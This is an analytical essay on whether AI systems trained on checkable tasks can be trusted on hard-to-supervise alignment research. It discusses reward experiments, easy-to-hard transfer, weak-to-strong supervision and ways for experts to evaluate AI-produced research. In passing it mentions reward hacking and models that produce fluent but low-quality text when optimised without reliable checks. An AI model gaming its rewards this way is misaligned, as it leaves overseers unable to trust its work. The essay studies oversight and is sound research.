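Now suppose the developer makes three independent attempts and reports only the best. At least one attempt succeeds 99.99% of the time if the plan will work and 99.2% of the time if it won't, so the reported success raises the reader's confidence in the plan only from 50% to 50.2%. The unreported failures would be more informative. If the full record was one success and two failures, a reader who saw it all should lower that confidence to about 7%.

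Ten successes in ten independent attempts, all of them reported, would raise the reader's confidence to 85%. But the successes are unlikely to be independent. If good coding and easy trial and error explain all ten, the tenth adds very little evidence to the first.

Most of the disagreement about transfer is about the 80% figure for how often a system with poor judgement would succeed in a demonstration. Someone who thinks checkable and hard tasks require much the same abilities would expect such a system to fail most demonstrations too. If it would succeed only 30% of the time, a single success should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 76%.

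### Training on a wider range of checkable tasks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason to expect transfer, based on the history of language models, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow set of fiction and did not do very well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by working out the rough relationship between them.

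Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He said "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks was already visible.

Patel objected that if models generalised so well, Amodei would not need to keep separating verifiable tasks from the rest. Amodei replied that he was almost sure of success because of this generalisation. If he was wrong, he expected models to master verifiable tasks and carry over much, but not all, of that skill to other tasks. The little fundamental doubt he had was about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel.

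He was talking about AI in general and gave no figures for transfer. Bowkis and colleagues consider the argument as a possible solution for alignment research and reject it. They grant that models write well and that writing is a fuzzy task. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on human ratings of it, or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. This direct training explains the good writing better than transfer from mathematics. It would not help with hard-to-supervise tasks, because people can't rate those reliably.

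Amodei's description is consistent with this explanation, since he lists subjective rewards, such as those based on human feedback, alongside objective rewards for mathematics and code. Telling the two explanations apart would require training a model only on checkable rewards and seeing how its open-ended work changed.

### What happened when researchers separated the rewards

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly on science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. Some copies received a reward when their final answer matched a stored one. Others received a score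 from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and had no access to the stored answers.

The table shows six of the eight training runs. MATH500 is a mathematics test with known answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often another AI model picks the trained model's replies over a reference model's.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
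|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, stored answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, stored answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

These results give Amodei's view some support. Training on stored answers alone produced about half of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 that chat training produced, and nearly three quarters of the improvement on Arena-Hard. The transfer is well above zero, although some of it may be fairly superficial, because a base model has had little practice at giving an orderly reply of any kind.

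Widening the range of checkable questions helped much less. Moving from mathematics to web questions raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by about five points and the Arena-Hard score by less than two. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many web questions, did no better, scoring 30.3% and 65.0% respectively. Yin and colleagues conclude that when the reward is based on stored answers, the quality of open-ended responses stays low whatever prompts are used. Amodei could fairly reply that he has in mind far larger models and a far wider range of tasks, including long agentic tasks that are nothing like exam questions.

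The MATH500 results are the most troubling for anyone trying to learn about hard tasks from checkable ones. Across all eight runs, the mathematics scores range from 77.6% to 81.0% and the AlpacaEval 2 scores from 29.9% to 61.2%. The correlation between them is only about 0.08, so someone who saw only the mathematics scores could not have told which model was best at conversation. The sample is small and the mathematics scores vary little. Across models of very different ability, the two scores would probably rise together, as they did when training began. But a checkable score that separates strong models from weak ones may be useless for choosing between models of similar strength.

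Transfer worked better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. Chat training, which used no stored answers, almost matched mathematics training on MATH500. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already capture part of what makes an answer correct. If so, developers might get further by improving their feedback on fuzzy tasks than by adding more checkable ones.

An AI judge gave the open-ended scores without known answers to check against. The model that did best had also been trained to score well with a reward model, which is a similar skill. It still led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics), so its lead didn't come only from writing longer replies. A judge's preference is a reasonable measure of chat because people can tell fairly well whether a reply is helpful, but on a hard-to-supervise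 task the same measure could rise while the work got worse.

Researchers who want better writing from models often train for it directly instead of relying on transfer from checkable tasks. For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a judge to compare two texts using principles of good writing, and used its verdicts as the reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a reward that learns to recognise expert writing, on the grounds that models optimised without a reliable check tend to produce fluent text of low quality. The use of direct training is weak evidence against transfer, since it may just be quicker, but it fits the explanation that Bowkis and colleagues prefer.

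### From easy problems to hard ones

An AI's skill might also transfer from easy problems to hard ones of the same kind. People could train it on simple alignment questions, where they can check its work, and hope that the skill extends to questions too difficult for them to check.

Earlier studies disagree about how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In the same year, Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalize from easy questions to hard ones even when the models answering the questions did not.

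Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the confusion came from using human opinions of difficulty. They took the results of thousands of language models on six public benchmarks and used item response theory, the method by which examiners estimate the difficulty of exam questions from candidates' answers. In their version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends only on the model's ability θ minus the question's difficulty β:

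P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Training on one group of questions usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but their performance got worse from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the training and test questions differed enough in difficulty, models sometimes did worse than they had with no training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern was broadly the same across the seven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

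I would not read this as proof that easy-to-hard transfer fails, and the design explains why.

Each group held only a tenth of a benchmark, about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but fewer than 80 for the smallest benchmark. The models had already been trained to follow instructions in general, so a few dozen extra questions could teach them little. Kordi and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers.

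Reinforcement learning may generalize better than plain supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained on small problems and tested on larger ones of the same kind. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. But when the test presented the same procedures in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or even negative until the researchers designed a two-stage training method to help with the change.

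Alignment researchers would need both kinds of transfer, because a safety assessment is harder than a benchmark question and looks very different from one. Variety in training seems to help somewhat. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned mathematics from a teacher model's feedback on their own attempts, and those that saw only very easy or only very hard problems generally fell behind those that saw a mixture.

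The hard problems in all this work were still checkable. Kordi and colleagues used benchmarks with known answers, and they warn that their conclusions may not extend to fields where reliable answers are difficult to obtain. On most benchmarks, they also found little relation between how hard a question is for models and how hard it is for people, so a question that most models get wrong can be easy for a person. The experiments therefore show how training carries over to questions that are hard for models, which may differ a great deal from questions that people can't judge.

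### Using a stand-in for the real task

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods, with people as the weak teachers, will extend AI's success on easily checked tasks to tasks that are hard to check. But the best method from its April 2026 study did much worse on coding than on mathematics.

Such a method would also be unusually ill-suited to hard-to-supervise tasks, because human mistakes on those tasks follow patterns. If a teacher grades research plans and gets 30% of them wrong at random, a strong student can learn to ignore the mistakes because they have no pattern. But if the teacher overrates every plan that contains impressive statistics, a student that learns this pattern will agree with the teacher more often.

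Bowkis and colleagues discuss a more general version of the idea, in which developers train a model on a "training proxy", a task that resembles the true one but is easier to supervise. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Training on the proxy might well help, since a model that predicts those results accurately may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But it would have learned only how models behave in those tests, and even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the tests measure honesty properly.

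Without a reliable way to score the experiments the model designs, the developer also cannot check whether the training worked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either come to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a proxy will work, or find better ways to evaluate the true task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can judge. They worry less about a model that does well in training and then badly in use, because developers can keep training on data from deployment.

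The strongest reply to every argument for transfer is that people can't check the results on the hard tasks, but this rules out only direct measurement. People often trust a process whose results they can't check. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can try to assess the physics, or can ask who wrote the book and how they worked. For an AI system, people can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can evaluate to tasks they can't, and examine its internal activity for signs of what it is trying to do. Neither method gives a success rate on the hard task, but both could justifiably change someone's confidence in the system's work on it.

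### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike thinks experts will be able to judge much of the work directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that they will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment is their field. The reader in the opening example would then need to infer less from success on checkable tasks.

This builds on the principle that evaluating something is usually easier than generating it, which Leike (2023) set out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He acknowledged some exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. But he claimed that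 academic research, including alignment research, follows this principle.

In the talk, Leike also described how AI could extend what people can evaluate. He sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, but to judge a level-two task they need an assistant that has learned only to do level-one tasks. A large codebase is on level two because a person might never find a subtle bug in it but can confirm the bug once an assistant points it out. Level-two research would have no flaws that people could confirm if somebody showed them. Leike admitted that knowing when to trust the assistant gets harder at higher levels, and he wondered whether society has any good way to tell which economic policies work.

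In the codebase example, confirming a reported bug is easy, but declaring the code free of bugs requires confidence that the assistant has reported them all. The second task matters more for a safety assessment. If a paper has five serious flaws and an assistant has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one in about 41% of such papers.

Evaluating research can also be easier than producing it and still be slow and unreliable. Judging a result might take a week when producing it took a year, and the judge might still be wrong one time in five. Leike's principle would hold in that case, but a developer who relied on the verdict could still deploy a dangerous model. Anthropic also expects that evaluation could become a bottleneck once AI can generate ideas easily, and warns that models' ideas could turn into an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. Leike's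 claim is narrower because it concerns an AI that does research at human level. Carlsmith agrees that such an AI should be substantially easier to evaluate than a superhuman one, though he doubts that clever procedures could enable a crowd of untrained workers to assess new string theory.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well experts detect errors by having one team use an agent to hide them in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would provide the detection rate for alignment research that the argument needs, but the errors would be planted, so the rate might not apply to natural ones. In the 2023 talk, Leike described a similar test on summaries, where people found more flaws when a model gave them critiques. When a listener asked about the deliberately flawed summaries, Leike agreed that people may have inserted flaws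 that weren't hard to find.

### Carlsmith's three grades of evaluation

How well experts can check research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds based on the tools people have for judging the result.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear quantitative measure | Lowering the rate of reward hacking, raising PGR |
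| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Testing how a trained behaviour generalises |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Threat models, overall strategies, safety cases |

Normal science requires a lot of judgement about whether an experiment was well conducted, what its results mean and what to try next. But a wrong interpretation usually makes predictions that other people can test. Carlsmith thinks people evaluate research less well where such tests are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Conceptual research, in his sense, has no such tests when people need to judge it. He compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements can persist indefinitely.

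Conceptual research can become testable. Early proposals for supervising AI through debate were conceptual because nobody had models good enough to try them. Researchers can now test parts of those proposals.

The agents in the April and August 2026 demonstrations worked on number-go-up tasks, so their success would have to carry over first to other experimental work and then to conceptual research. Carlsmith makes the second step easier to accept by arguing that an AI system's experiments on supervision, generalisation and models' internal activity would help people decide which conceptual work to trust. He doesn't assume that a system good at experiments will also be good at philosophy.

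He is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He thinks the main need is much more empirical work like today's. But he accepts that the safety case for such a system is partly conceptual, because someone must combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

The argument has two weak points. First, the methods of supervision would also need testing on conceptual questions, which Carlsmith concedes is harder because the truth is less accessible and experts agree less about what good work is. A method that performs well on physics problems may fail on strategy, so the question of transfer applies to the judge too. Second, the plan needs AI to automate normal science first, and the two agents that tackled unpublished research questions in 2026 ran their experiments competently but chose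 badly after disappointing results. Two agents are a small sample, but choosing what to do after a disappointing result is a large part of normal science.

Even so, this seems the most promising argument for transfer, because it can succeed by degrees. Every improvement in evaluating research makes the next piece of research a little easier to judge. Under Amodei's argument, by contrast, a developer has no way to notice if the generalisation stops just short of the tasks that matter.

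### Two ways to test transfer

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of stand-in for tasks that nobody can score. One is a sandwiching task, which specialists can judge but other people can't. Researchers could compare how well non-specialists supervise an AI system on it with and without a particular oversight method. Bowman and colleagues used a similar design in 2022, but their questions had clear-cut answers, and they used stored answers in place of specialists' judgments. A version closer to alignment research would use a task such as deciding how far a medical trial supports a proposed treatment. The specialists would have to agree with one another enough for their verdict to count as an answer.

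The other stand-in is research that people finished after the model's training data ended. An agent could receive a project's notes, meeting records and code up to some point and continue the work, and graders could compare its choices with what the human team did and found. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models for some of these experiments, because more research has come out since those models' training data ended.

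Developers and outside researchers have already tried versions of this, including the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues and Anthropic's test of next steps in real research sessions. In Anthropic's test, the newer model did better than the older one. It was presumably better at checkable tasks too, so the result is modest evidence that performance on the two kinds of task improves together. It doesn't show that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, since a newer model differs from an older one in many other ways.

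Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment in which researchers train models on different proxies and see which training most improves performance on finished research. Starting every run from the same model, as Yin and colleagues did, would rule out most other explanations. Researchers could also check whether the proxy scores predicted the research scores. They would need a fair number of training runs, because with only ten, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

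A system with poor judgement should find this test much harder than a benchmark. A sceptic could still object that people had already solved all of these problems. Finished projects also tend to be ones that produced an answer, and an agent might reach a different conclusion that is just as good. If systems good enough for the plan would pass 60% of the time and other systems 20% of the time, a reader who was 50% confident that a system was good enough would become 75% confident after a pass and 33% confident after a failure.
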